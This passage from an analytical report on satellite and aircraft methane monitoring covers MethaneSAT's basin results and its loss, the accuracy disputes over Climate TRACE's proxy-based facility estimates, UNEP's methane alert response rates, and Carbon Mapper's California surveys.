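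At 408 tonnes per hour, the basin alone would emit about 3.6 million tonnes of methane in a year. By comparison, the IEA estimated that all the very large oil and gas leaks satellites detected worldwide in 2024 released nearly 5 million tonnes.

The fourfold gap in the Permian probably overstates the inventory's error, because EPA's gridded figures are for 2020 and the satellite took its measurements in 2024 and 2025, when the industry was bigger. If production had grown by half and emissions had kept pace, the gap would shrink to about 2.7 times. A spokesperson for S&P Global Energy, a research firm, attributed the discrepancy to the way EPA requires companies to report, according to Inside Climate News' *Senator Launches Investigation Into Methane Pollution in the Permian Basin*. That may explain why the inventory is low, but it doesn't change how much methane was measured. Recent estimates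 from Sentinel-5P and MethaneAIR, an aircraft that carries a similar instrument, are close to MethaneSAT's. MethaneAIR measured a Permian loss rate of 2.4% in 2023, although that is a share of all the gas produced, not only the gas sold.

### Many small sources

The EDF-led study that attributed 70% of US onshore oil and gas methane to sources below 100 kg per hour also found that 30% comes from sites below 10 kg per hour, according to MethaneSAT. The study estimates the national total at about 15 million tonnes a year, so these smallest sites emit about 4.5 million. A site emitting 10 kg per hour releases 88 tonnes a year, so there must be at least 51,000 sites below that rate.

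Nobody could deal with that many sites by sending a notice about each one, even with a perfect satellite. Governments would have to rely on rules for all wells, such as regular inspections or a ban on equipment that vents by design.

Old wells that produce little seem to emit a large share of the methane. In the MethaneSAT assessment, 40% of the methane from production areas in eight US basins came from places with less than 7% of the output. Those places released around nine times as much methane per unit of production as the rest. Regulators can use a regional map to find such areas, though not to identify which valve is leaking.

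### Texas and New Mexico

The most politically useful result came from the Delaware, a part of the Permian that straddles the Texas-New Mexico border. Williams and colleagues report loss rates of 2.8% in the Texas portion and 1.0% in the New Mexico portion, although their discussion gives 3.1% and 1.3% for the same area. The Texas rate is more than twice the New Mexico rate in both pairs of figures.

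The MethaneSAT team credits the difference to rules that New Mexico began introducing in 2021. These limit venting and flaring, and require companies to capture 98% of their gas by the end of 2026. Texas has no equivalent. The comparison is fairly good because the two sides produce similar amounts of gas, and about 40% of the wells on each are less than five years old. But pipeline capacity also affects how much gas companies waste, and the satellite launched three years after the rules began, so it could not measure New Mexico's emissions before the rules.

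For the earlier period, Williams and colleagues cite a study that used Sentinel-5P data to estimate that New Mexico's loss rate fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 2.1% in 2023. This makes it more likely that the rules worked, but the loss rate can fall without much change in total emissions. Production in New Mexico's part of the Delaware has more than doubled since 2020. If output doubles while the loss rate falls that much, emissions fall by only about 7%. Charlie Barrett, who films leaks for the nonprofit Oilfield Witness, told Inside Climate News that he had seen no progress in New Mexico's Permian.

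### Who used the data

New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, publicised the Delaware comparison in September 2025. According to nm.news, she credited the state's rules with generating $152 million. She was defending existing rules, so the data may have helped protect them but cannot have caused them.

The clearest official use of the data was by Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate's environment committee, who cited the fourfold gap in letters to the eight largest Permian producers on 18 March 2026. He asked how they measured and limited their methane and requested answers by 1 April, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Recent satellite data show methane emissions four times higher than industry reports*. His party was in the minority, so he could not compel them to reply. Before the deadline, Chevron told Inside Climate News that it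 looked forward to working with him. EOG Resources sent the outlet a sustainability report that gave its methane emissions as 0.04% of its US gas production. The other six did not respond to the outlet. The committee's announcement and this coverage both predate the deadline, so they don't show what the companies eventually told the senator.

EOG's figure is a tiny fraction of the Permian average, but MethaneSAT's regional data cannot show whether it is right. Williams and colleagues could not assign emissions to individual operators because different companies' wells are so close together. EOG may be much cleaner than its neighbours, or it may be undercounting. Any producer in the basin can say that the excess comes from someone else, so a regional total is more useful to a regulator writing general rules than to anyone trying to get a particular company to act.

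The MethaneSAT team aimed its San Joaquin results at California's air regulator. EDF's experts blame the San Joaquin's high emissions on an exemption for more than 27,000 heavy-oil wells. The regulator could end that exemption in a plan now due by January 2027. There is no documented sign that the regulator has relied on the data.

When the satellite failed, MethaneSAT praised its "lasting influence on both industry and regulators worldwide" but gave no example. Its review of 2025 lists nearly 800 people with access to the data, 10 scientific papers, and 23 conferences and events. These figures show that researchers and analysts were interested. But none of the sources (the review, MBIE's report and the press coverage) names a repair, a new rule, a court decision or a gas purchase that resulted from the data, although MethaneSAT would have had good reason to publicise one.

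Timing may be part of the explanation. The global assessment appeared more than seven months after the satellite failed, and the peer-reviewed study of the six regions came out in May 2026. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was delaying and repealing federal methane rules, so the US agency best placed to use the findings was weakening regulation. Better evidence may still influence rules in a few years, but the industry it describes will have changed by then.

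### Depending on one spacecraft

EDF planned for five years of operation and got about one year of data. At a total of $88 million, each year of measurements cost about five times the intended amount, which was less than $18 million. There was no second satellite to take over. Jon Coifman, a MethaneSAT spokesperson, told Corporate Knights that a conventional NASA-type mission would have had "back-ups for the back-ups", but that this would have made the project slower and put it "totally beyond our reach".

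That was a defensible choice for a charity, but it meant that one fault could end the whole programme. If each satellite has a 70% chance of lasting five years and failures are independent, the chance of two satellites both failing in that time is only 9%. Two copies with the same thrusters and circuit boards might well fail for the same reason, so a second satellite of a different design would be better protection. It would also cost more, and donors would have to pay for it before they knew whether the first one worked.

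EDF has not committed to a replacement. Steven Hamburg, who leads the project, told Inside Climate News that another satellite was possible, and that new ones from Japan and the European Union would add to the monitoring network. For now, Carbon Mapper's two Tanager satellites don't provide regional totals, and Sentinel-5P's totals are coarser than MethaneSAT's were.

The archive is intact, with nearly 2,000 files available through a web portal and Google's cloud services. Researchers can refine their estimates as methods improve, but they cannot measure the same fields again with the same instrument. If a producer in Texas says it has halved its emissions since 2025, the archive contains a baseline for the region but no later figure to compare with it.

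Aircraft can fill some of that gap. EDF resumed MethaneAIR flights over priority areas in the summer of 2025. The farm research has also continued, with 97 satellite measurements and aerial surveys of more than 200 North American sites. Its scientists had planned for a satellite failure and chosen Sentinel-5P as one alternative source, according to Earth Sciences New Zealand's *Loss of contact with MethaneSAT satellite won't stop agricultural emissions research*. But aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace. MethaneAIR can return to the Permian, but it would need the government's agreement to fly over Turkmenistan, where measured emissions differed most from the inventories.

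## Estimating emissions from proxies: Climate TRACE and the dispute over its accuracy

MethaneAIR needs permission to fly over a gas field, but Climate TRACE can publish a figure for almost any gas field, power plant or steelworks without measuring its emissions. The coalition first published only country and sector totals, then added figures for more than 70,000 individual sources in November 2022 (Climate TRACE, *Release Notes*, 2022). Its monthly estimates for individual facilities now cover 74% of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions, as Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025) report in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*. To cover that much, it has to rely heavily on proxies and averages, which can give a reasonable national total but a badly wrong figure for a particular plant.

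### From a cloud of vapour to tonnes of carbon dioxide

For most sectors, Climate TRACE uses some version of two equations:

activity = capacity × capacity factor

emissions = activity × emission factor

A facility's capacity is the most it could produce, and its capacity factor is the share of that maximum it actually produces. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of output, usually an average for the fuel and type of equipment.

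The capacity factor is often the hardest of these to find, because many countries don't publish what each power plant generates. Climate TRACE members Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, inferred it from white clouds of water vapour. When a plant is running, these clouds rise from large cooling towers and from chimneys with wet scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the smoke. The team matched satellite images of plants in the United States, Europe and Australia to hourly records of the plants' electricity output. They then trained models to estimate from an image whether a plant was running and how hard, and averaged the estimates over 30 days.

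If the models give a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt coal plant an average capacity factor of 0.60, its estimated generation would be 1,000 × 0.60 × 8,760 hours, or about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit 5.0 million tonnes. For US plants outside the training set, the typical error in the annual capacity factor was 0.14. An error of that size would change this plant's estimate by about 1.2 million tonnes, or 23%.

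A methane plume is the pollutant itself, whereas the vapour is only a sign, sometimes an unreliable one, that the plant is running. Vapour is hard to see in hot, dry weather. The satellites also pass in mid-morning, so the models can misjudge a plant that runs mainly in the evening. If an operator switches off the scrubbers, the vapour from the chimney disappears and the plant may look idle while it is releasing more sulphur. At three Turkish plants with scrubbers, the single-image models underestimated the capacity factor by 0.3 to 0.4 on average, and Couture and colleagues list idle scrubbers among the possible causes of such errors.

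The models did better in India, where the team had not trained them. For 50 Indian plants, the errors in capacity factor were similar to those for US training plants. But in Australia, the emissions estimates were no better than estimates based on national averages.

The method also works only for plants with suitable towers or scrubbers. Couture and colleagues applied it to 1,042 plants, which were 3% of the world's fossil fuel power plants but emitted about 32% of the carbon dioxide from all such plants. For the remaining plants, Climate TRACE multiplied each plant's capacity by the national average capacity factor for its fuel.

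### Where the methane figures come from

Most of Climate TRACE's methane figures also come from models. RMI, a US energy nonprofit, produces the oil and gas estimates, and WattTime and Global Energy Monitor produce those for coal mines, according to Climate TRACE's *Data Licensing, Schema, and Citation Guide* (2026). RMI's slides, published by the Belfer Center (2025), describe engineering models of oil and gas systems and how analysts compare the results with measurements taken from above. *Estimating Emissions Intensities from Equivalent Barrels of Oil* (Gordon, 2025) describes using RMI's main model together with satellite data.

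Measurements inform the oil and gas figures, but a figure for a particular field doesn't mean that a satellite detected methane there. Many dairy farms and rice fields release too little for satellites such as GHGSat to detect, so their figures have to come from models. Climate TRACE also reproduces some country totals from outside datasets, and its *Terms of Use* lists several categories where it does so, including "other fossil fuel operations".

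Modelled emissions estimates can be badly wrong for a single landfill. Exterra JSC's *New Research Sheds Light on Waste Emission Sources & Trends*, a trade newsletter, describes a satellite survey of 151 waste sites in 47 countries, which found little correlation between traditional estimates and satellite measurements. A landfill operator could therefore reasonably dispute a modelled figure, although the true figure might well be higher. A research brief from the Salata Institute (2025) describes a US study in which operators' own model-based reports may have understated emissions by as much as six-fold, on average, at the landfills studied.

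### The comparison with US power plants

The main published criticism comes from Kevin Gurney's group at Northern Arizona University. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compares Climate TRACE's figures with Vulcan, an inventory that the group produces. For power plants, Vulcan uses hourly emissions data and fuel records that plants file with federal agencies. Its uncertainty is about 15%, according to Northern Arizona University's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database*. Gurney discloses that he owns a stake in a company that distributes Vulcan. That is a reason to want a second comparison, but the federal records are much better evidence of what a plant burned than a national average is.

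The team matched 1,791 plants by location and name. The table gives the results for 2019, with percentages calculated from the published totals.

| | Plants estimated with satellite models | Plants estimated with national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Plants compared | 65 | 1,726 |
| Combined emissions, compared with Vulcan | 6% lower | 13% lower |
| Plants within 20% of Vulcan | 43% | 9% |
| Sum of all plants' errors, ignoring direction, as a share of Vulcan's total | 24% | 62% |

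Among the plants estimated with national averages, Climate TRACE underestimated some by a combined 106 million tonnes of carbon and overestimated others by 69 million. These errors partly cancelled, so the total was only 37 million tonnes too low, although most of the individual figures were far off.

The satellite models were much more accurate, though their estimates were still off by more than 20% at most plants. Climate TRACE had used them for less than 4% of the US plants compared, which is hard to reconcile with its publicity about training AI on data from hundreds of satellites. But the plants it did use them for were mostly large and produced 28% of the emissions in the comparison.

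Gurney and colleagues mainly blame the national capacity factors. Climate TRACE assumed 0.33 for gas plants, but almost a third of those in the comparison had a capacity factor of about 0.02, probably because many run only when demand peaks. For a 100-megawatt plant with a capacity factor of 0.02, the method gives about 289,000 megawatt-hours a year instead of 17,500, so the emissions estimate is more than 16 times too high.

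This explanation is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that, for plants estimated this way, Climate TRACE's figure was on average 50% lower than Vulcan's. The study reports more than 700 plants with differences beyond −95%. By its measure, a gas plant with an assumed capacity factor of 0.33 would have to run at over 90% of capacity for its estimate to be that much too low, and few do. Assuming 0.33 for plants that hardly run should push the average error upwards. The minus sign may be reversed, or some other error may be pulling the estimates down. The individual errors are large either way, but the claim that Climate TRACE underestimates the typical US plant by half looks doubtful.

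### The comparison with city traffic

The second study is about roads. Climate TRACE's models, trained on US traffic counts, estimate the number of vehicles on each road from satellite images. Analysts multiply traffic by road length, then apply average figures for the mix of vehicles and the fuel each type burns.

*Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) compared two releases of Climate TRACE's vehicle emissions estimates for 2021 with Vulcan's estimates. The 2024 release's total for 599 urban areas was 77% above Vulcan's. The 2025 release drew city boundaries differently, and its total for 260 urban areas was 51% below Vulcan's. Vulcan's road figures are also modelled, but on average they agreed closely with estimates from 810 roadside traffic counters.

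The study's main figure for the 2025 release is a mean difference of 70%. Gurney and colleagues divide the gap between two estimates by the average of the two, so an estimate half the size of another differs from it by 67%. A 70% difference therefore means that Climate TRACE's figures were a little under half of Vulcan's.

Most of the shortfall came from a final adjustment, in which Climate TRACE multiplied its traffic estimates by 0.3255 to make them consistent with the national total in EDGAR, the global database. Before that, its models had put total traffic only about 12% above Vulcan's, and its emissions were 50% above Vulcan's, partly because it assumed higher fuel use per mile than Vulcan did. The adjustment reduced the city figures to less than half of Vulcan's.

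Almost every city's figure was too low, so these errors could not cancel out as the power plant errors could. The estimates still had a correlation of 0.99 with Vulcan's, but even a crude estimate based on population would probably correlate well, because big cities have far more traffic than small ones.

### Climate TRACE's reply and its revisions

Climate TRACE (2026) replied three days after the road study appeared. It said that a bug in its late March 2025 release had affected its city figures but not its other road data, and that it had published corrected data that May. Gurney's team submitted the study in October 2025, when the March data were already out of date. Climate TRACE says its city figures now differ from Vulcan's by an average of 6–7%, and its national and county figures by no more than 1.4%.

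If those numbers are right, the study no longer describes the current city data, and the 70% error is out of date. Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* quotes Gurney as saying that the data "significantly underestimate over half" of fossil carbon dioxide emissions in US cities. That conclusion combines the road and power plant results, so it would also need revising.

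Climate TRACE left other criticisms unanswered in its reply. It did not say what the bug was or mention the 0.3255 factor, which Gurney and colleagues present as part of the method. It also did not explain why the 2024 release had been far too high, or defend applying a US average vehicle mix to every US city. An average difference of 6–7% could also hide larger errors in individual cities if Climate TRACE let overestimates and underestimates cancel out when calculating it.

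The two sides also give different accounts of their contact. In a passage about unclear documentation, Gurney and colleagues write that the Climate TRACE team did not answer "multiple inquiries". Climate TRACE says the researchers did not contact it about their results before publication. Both statements could be true, and either a reply to the inquiries or a discussion of the results might have revealed the bug.

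The reply did not deal with power plants. In a conference abstract, *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant CO2 emissions*, Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2026) report that an updated comparison found "both improved and degraded convergence", but they give no figures. The newer data may have improved the estimates for some plants and worsened them for others.

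Climate TRACE is now working with Crosswalk Labs, which distributes Vulcan, to improve its road estimates. This should help users in the United States. But if Climate TRACE adopts Vulcan's data, agreement between the two will no longer be an independent check, and it would be little evidence of accuracy in Lagos or Jakarta.

Climate TRACE explains on its website that each monthly release can also change estimates for past years. Such revisions are sensible while the dataset is still improving, but anyone using a figure in a dispute should cite the release it came from. A city official who relied on the April 2025 road data would have had a very different figure by June.

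### Why a good total can contain bad figures

If errors at different facilities are independent, they partly cancel when analysts add the facilities up. Suppose 1,000 equal-sized plants each have a typical error of 60%. The typical error in their total is 60% divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 2%. But an error that all the plants share doesn't shrink. With a shared error of *b*, independent errors of *s* and *n* plants, the typical error in the total is

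√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

If *b* is 10%, the total in this example is off by about 10%, no matter how many plants analysts add. The estimates for US power plants had both kinds of error, while those for city roads had mostly the shared kind.

A national total can also be right because analysts started with it. Lancellotti and colleagues describe filling gaps by distributing coarser data across individual facilities. If a country's steelworks emit 50 million tonnes and an analyst divides that among ten plants by capacity, the ten figures will add up to the right total. But an inspector couldn't use them to find out which plant emits more than its capacity suggests.

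Accusing one facility requires much more accuracy. Across 207 plants, Couture and colleagues' typical error in annual emissions was 2.04 million tonnes. Suppose a plant reports 3 million tonnes and the model gives 5 million. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about one in six plants that reported accurately would have an estimate at least 2 million tonnes too high. Screening 600 such plants at that threshold would produce about 100 false accusations. The real number would depend on the plants' sizes and on the models' tendency to underestimate. A gap like this is a reason to ask the operator for fuel records, but it doesn't prove that the operator lied. The same would apply to a data centre whose power use outsiders had inferred from its cooling.

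A methane plume is better evidence against a single site than an estimate from proxies. The estimated emission rate may be off by half, but a plume that analysts have traced correctly still shows that gas was escaping from the site.

Climate TRACE calls its figures "current best estimates" and rates its confidence in each source's capacity, activity and emission factor on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". These ratings help readers decide which figures to check more closely. They don't give a margin of error, though Lancellotti and colleagues say numerical uncertainties are available on request.

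### Who has used the estimates

The best-documented uses are in supply chains. Altana, which makes software for managing suppliers, has replaced country averages with Climate TRACE's facility estimates. A buyer can now compare two factories in the same country, but the comparison may reveal little where the facility estimates come from national averages. In June 2025 Climate TRACE also announced a project with TASA Analytics and an unnamed global carmaker to cut emissions from steel and aluminium supplies. Gurney and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that Boeing, Tesla and General Motors were signing up to use the data.

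None of these accounts names a supplier that lost a contract, a plant that changed its fuel or an investor who sold a holding because of a Climate TRACE estimate. Companies may have made such decisions privately, since few explain publicly why they chose one steel mill over another.

Governments could benefit more, particularly where official data are old. Iran and Algeria last submitted national inventories to the UN for the year 2000, and Qatar for 2007, according to Lancellotti and colleagues. A recent modelled total is probably more useful than an inventory that old, even with a sizeable error. But there is no documented case of a government changing a rule or a budget because of a modelled total.

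Lancellotti and colleagues also report that Climate TRACE's estimates were more than three times what several companies had disclosed, especially in the energy sector. Some of those companies may well be under-reporting. But Climate TRACE's method gave a figure 16 times too high for a gas plant that hardly ran, so a threefold gap at a single facility could equally be an error in the estimate. The gap is more persuasive evidence of under-reporting for a company with hundreds of sites, provided the estimates don't all err in the same direction.

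## The UN alert log: how often governments and companies answered

Climate TRACE publishes its estimates for readers to act on, whereas UNEP's alert system, MARS, sends each alert to a particular government and records whether anyone answers. UNEP received answers to about 1% of its alerts in 2024 and 13% by June 2026. Governments and companies do answer more often than they used to, but UNEP changed how it counted in between, so the improvement was probably smaller than it looks.

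### From satellite image to public record

UNEP's analysts use data from 35 satellites, but only 17 supply images for alerts. The other 18 provide older records, some from as early as 1982, which help show how long a site has been leaking. The process has six steps.

1. Screening: analysts use area flux mappers to find regions with raised methane and plumes above 10 tonnes per hour, then look for the source with point-source imagers. Software checks each new image first.
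2. Review: the experts who check each candidate plume look for cloud, smoke and patches of ground that imitate methane. They also check that the plume fits the wind direction and the history of the site.
3. Attribution: software can't do this part because, as Mateo-Garcia and colleagues explain, nobody keeps a complete and current list of who owns the world's oil and gas sites.
4. Notice: the email, which UNEP sends within about a week, gives the coordinates, the time, the estimated leak rate and pictures of the plume. It also rates how often the site has leaked over the past six months, from "sporadic" (a plume in up to 20% of good images) to "persistent" (at least 80%).
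5. Follow-up: a few days later, a case manager asks what happened and requests a feedback form. Analysts keep checking new images of the site.
6. Publication: 30 days after the alert, UNEP posts the detection online and states whether it has received an answer.

UNEP counts an alert as answered only when a government's focal point sends back detailed information about the event, not just an email confirming receipt. Argus Media, an energy news service, reports that UNEP sent 1,225 notices in the first nine months of 2024 and that recipients acknowledged 43% of them. They explained the source and any repair in only 15 cases, or 1.2%. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that the answers came from Algeria, Azerbaijan, Nigeria and the United States.

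Nine months for the 1,200 or so notices fits UNEP's later totals better than the two years Gas Outlook reported. UNEP sent notices for about 1,855 plumes before 2025. If it had spread the first 1,225 over the whole period since the pilot began in January 2023, it would have had to send the other 630 in the last three months of 2024, at more than three times its previous pace.

### The change in counting

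| Date of figures | Share answered | What UNEP counted | Verified mitigations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1% | Notices about individual plumes | 6 |
| October 2025 | Just over 12% | Sources | 25 in 10 countries |
| June 2026 | 13% | Sources, over 12 months | More than 40 in 10 countries |
| November 2026 | – | – | 46 in 13 countries |

During 2025, UNEP began grouping plumes by source instead of treating each one separately. Its response rate is now the number of sources it has received an answer about, divided by the number it has sent alerts about, over a rolling 12 months (New Energy World, *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions*, 2026). The 2024 figure was the number of answers divided by the number of plume notices.

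The response rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by notice or by source. Suppose UNEP sends a notice for each plume it reports, 90 from one site and one from each of ten others, and governments explain four of those ten. They have then answered 4 of 100 notices, or 4%, but have answered for 4 of 11 sources, or 36%.

Data from the MARS-S2L detection model allow a rough estimate of the response rate by source. In 26 months, the model produced 2,776 detections that led to notices. These came from 458 sources, or about six detections each. If the 1,225 notices in 2024 were similar, they concerned roughly 200 sources. If the 15 answers were all about different sources, the response rate by source was already about 7%. The rise to 12% would then be less than twofold, not the "twelve-fold increase" UNEP reported.

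The number of answers has clearly grown, however. UNEP's 2025 report said that over 900 sources, 88% of the total, had gone unanswered. That implies at least 1,020 sources, of which governments had answered for about 120. In the first nine months of 2024, UNEP received 15 answers.

The later rise from 12% to 13% is too small to mean much, and some of it may be rounding. Future rates may be hard to compare with earlier ones because UNEP extended its alerts to coal mines and waste sites in May 2026 (Down To Earth, *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors*). If landfill operators answer less often than oil companies, the overall rate could fall even while the oil companies' own rate rises.

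### How many leaks ended in a repair

By mid-2026 UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts, and by November it had verified 46 mitigations, equal to about 0.9% of the alerts. This is not the share of leaks that operators repaired, because the 5,000 includes repeated alerts about the same source. A pipeline that UNEP reports 30 times adds 30 alerts but needs only one repair.

It is better to compare mitigated sources with alerted sources. UNEP documented 19 mitigations between its 2024 and 2025 reports, when it had alerted governments to about 1,020 sources, or roughly one mitigation for every 50 sources. If all 19 were among the 120 or so sources that received answers, about one answered source in six had a confirmed mitigation. Both fractions are approximate, because UNEP doesn't say whether the 1,020 sources and the 19 mitigations cover exactly the same months. It may be possible to calculate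 better figures from the downloadable lists of sources, plumes and country response rates on UNEP's *Eye on Methane* website.

Even an exact version of these fractions wouldn't be a repair rate, because it would leave out any repair that nobody reported to UNEP.

The country totals are slightly inconsistent. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave the June 2026 total as over 40 mitigations in 10 countries. Sustainability Online reports that UNEP then confirmed five more, in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico. UNEP had already documented repairs in Iraq and Kazakhstan, so the new cases could have raised the number of countries to at most 12, not 13. The most likely explanation is that the June announcement repeated the number of countries from the 2025 report.

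The climate effect depends more on the size of the leaks than on their number. The 19 mitigated leaks released a combined 52 tonnes of methane per hour. If all of them would otherwise have continued for a year, stopping them prevented about 456,000 tonnes of emissions, or 9% of what satellites detected from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024. The true figure must be lower, because several of these leaks were short. UNEP estimates that 125,000 tonnes were "addressed" in the five newest cases. EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026) reported this as methane eliminated, but the figure may include gas that escaped before the repairs.

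### Which countries answer

The IEA lists Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen among the countries with response rates to alerts close to 100%, and UNEP adds Oman. Nine countries that have received alerts had a response rate of 0% when the IEA compiled its figures in early 2026.

Turkmenistan received almost 170 notifications in 2025, the second-highest number in the world, and gave no feedback for 79% of the sources, according to Progres.online, a website that covers the country. Yet eight leaks there have stopped after alerts, the same number as in Kazakhstan and the most of any country. Mexico answers nearly every alert, but UNEP reported in 2025 that a persistent source in the Gulf of Mexico was still leaking after initial efforts to deal with it. The national oil company, Pemex, was studying what new infrastructure it would need.

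UNEP says that countries with higher response rates tend to have more mitigations. One would expect this even if answering had no effect on repairs, because UNEP usually learns about a repair from the answer. UNEP also accepts that a low response rate doesn't always mean indifference, since some governments lack the equipment or staff to investigate.

Earthworks, an American environmental group, cites a response rate of 2% for the United States. It also cites an IEA count of 1,300 very large oil and gas emission events in the country since 2022, about 10% of the global total. The response rate measures replies, not repairs, so it can't support Earthworks' conclusion that companies "just don't seem to take action". It does show that the US government rarely sends information back, even though it has much greater technical resources than Yemen.

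### Whether focal points make governments answer

In countries with a focal point, UNEP receives answers for nearly a third of the sources in its alerts, compared with 2% across the 14 alerted countries without one. The IEA infers that naming a focal point has "a clear effect" on the response rate and recommends it as a government's first step.

A focal point probably helps, because an official who deals with oil companies every week can reach the right operator faster than a diplomat can.

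But the gap of about 30 percentage points probably overstates the effect, because cooperative governments were probably more willing to name a focal point in the first place. UNEP's definition of an answer also widens the gap, because it requires a reply from a focal point. A country without one may struggle to give an answer that counts, even if the operator has investigated the leak. UNEP must make some exceptions, because the response rate in the 14 countries without a focal point is above zero.

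Response rates also vary widely among countries with focal points. Yemen, Turkmenistan and the United States are all on UNEP's 2025 list, but Yemen answered about 100% of its alerts, Turkmenistan about 20% and the United States about 2%. The focal point's position may explain part of the difference, since someone with no authority over operators can do much less with an alert. Yemen's focal point works in the national oil company, close to the crews who can investigate an alert. In Argentina, the provinces own the natural resources, and provincial focal points have answered every alert.

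A better test would compare the change in each country's response rate after it named a focal point with the change over the same period in countries that hadn't yet named one. If Brazil's rate rose just after it named someone while similar countries' rates stayed flat, the focal point would be a plausible cause. This comparison could still mislead, because a new minister might name a focal point and order companies to cooperate at the same time. UNEP could get stronger evidence by offering willing countries help with focal points in random order.

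Globally, the number of focal points and the response rate rose together, but this doesn't settle whether focal points raised the response rate, because UNEP was also training officials, contacting governments more often and changing how it counted. By early 2026 the IEA counted 24 countries with focal points, one fewer than UNEP had listed a few months before, and nine subnational governments, up from six.

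### What happened at the repaired sites

The strongest evidence that an alert led to a repair comes from Neuquén, an Argentine province where companies need a permit to vent gas. After an alert, provincial officials inspected the site and found that the operator had vented gas without burning it, contrary to its initial reports. They gave the company two days to produce a permit and ten days to stop venting and install a remote ignition system. Within a few weeks, satellite images showed the flare burning and no plume. Because the operator had given officials an inaccurate account, they probably would not have inspected the site without the alert.

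Many of the other cases are weaker evidence that UNEP's notices prompted the fixes. UNEP's reporting from the second half of 2025 describes 12 mitigations in some detail, and five of those leaks ended within about two days. They include the four-hour release at Zaggut and a leak from an Argentine separator that failed on 7 June 2025 and was working again on 9 June. Some of these operators had probably fixed the problem before UNEP's notice arrived. UNEP had also sent an earlier notice about one of the five sources, in October 2024, which might have had some influence.

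UNEP observed a persistent leak in Iraq from late 2023, but the plume had gone by September 2024. The operator later confirmed that it had dug up and repaired a gas pipeline. This is good evidence of a repair, but UNEP gives no evidence that an alert prompted it. At another Iraqi site, Al-Akkas, UNEP detected a pipeline leak on 17 April 2025 and the operator repaired it at the end of May. The timing is consistent with an alert leading to the repair, but a routine inspection could also have led to it.

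Mateo-Garcia and colleagues credit notices based on MARS-S2L detections with ending six persistent leaks in the model's first 20 months of use. One was the decades-old leak in Algeria, where officials and the operator confirmed that they had acted because of the alerts. In Libya, the team ran the model on images of more than 300 oil and gas facilities and found a previously unreported source. The operator traced the methane to tanks of oil-based drilling mud, then used up the mud in its operations. The operator probably learned of the emissions from the alert, although it might eventually have used the mud anyway.

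Alerts have also led to useful work that doesn't appear in the count of mitigations. One Iraqi flare keeps going out because of a structural fault in the stack. UNEP's notices help the operator relight it quickly while engineers work on a permanent repair. In Yemen, crews have replaced more than 50 leaking valves at one site, but many more still leak. A Nigerian operator investigated two emission events and found that vandals had damaged a wellhead, which it then repaired.

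### The response timetable and the 80% goal

The IEA and UNEP have proposed deadlines for governments. An official first classifies each leak by its size and whether the site has leaked before. Any leak above 5 tonnes per hour goes straight to Level 1. The table gives the maximum number of days for each step.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign an official and classify the leak | 1 | 2 | 3 |
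| Notify the operator | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Operator finds the source, repairs it or plans a repair, and reports back | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Official checks the report and follows up | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Official records the event and informs UNEP | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The deadlines aren't binding, and an operator can meet them with a plan instead of a repair if the work is expensive or needs a shutdown. The IEA therefore advises governments to give focal points legal authority to demand information and repairs. It also suggests governments keep operators' feedback forms confidential, so companies are less reluctant to fill them in. Confidentiality may produce more honest answers, but outsiders would have less chance to check them.

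The speed of repair matters a good deal at these leak rates. A leak of 5 tonnes an hour releases 1,200 tonnes after the alert if the operator takes 10 days to repair it, and 3,600 tonnes if the operator takes 30 days.

UNEP publishes every detection after 30 days, although the slower timetables allow 60 or 90 days for an answer. A government on schedule can therefore appear in the public record as having failed to reply. Its annual response rate may be too low for the same reason. If alerts arrived evenly through the year and a government took the full 90 days to answer each one, about a quarter of the past year's alerts would be unanswered at any time. Its response rate would then be about 75%, unless UNEP excludes recent alerts.

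That would be just short of the goal UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced in June 2026, to help countries raise their response rates to 80% by 2030. Only 10 countries had reached that level. Global Issues described the goal as helping countries "investigate and fix" 80% of major leaks, but the announced goal is to investigate them and put them "on a path to mitigation". A country could therefore meet the target by fully explaining its leaks and planning repairs, even if many of the leaks continued.

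UNEP can't reach an 80% response rate worldwide by working only with governments that already have focal points. If UNEP receives answers for about 32% of sources in countries with focal points, 2% in countries without them and 12% overall, then about a third of the sources are in countries with focal points. Even if those governments answered every alert, the global rate would be about 35%. The other 45 percentage points would have to come from countries without focal points, which have so far answered very few alerts.

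## Following up with operators: Carbon Mapper's aircraft surveys and Tanager satellites

UNEP usually alerts a government, which then has to reach the operator. Carbon Mapper and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, mostly write to operators directly and get more answers. During CARB's research flights, operators answered 94% of the notices, and in 40% of cases they stopped a leak they hadn't known about. No other programme has published results that good. They may be due more to CARB's authority over the companies than to the quality of its images.

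### The California flights

The method began with aircraft, which fly close enough to detect much smaller leaks than a satellite can. From 3 km up, the sensor has 3-metre pixels and can detect a source emitting 5 to 10 kg of methane per hour. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers surveyed nearly 300,000 pieces of equipment in California and found 564 sources. The largest 10% of these released about half of the methane. Carbon Mapper's *California Mitigation Examples* (2022) counts 44 facilities that voluntarily corrected a problem between 2017 and 2021, though later flights had confirmed only some of the fixes.

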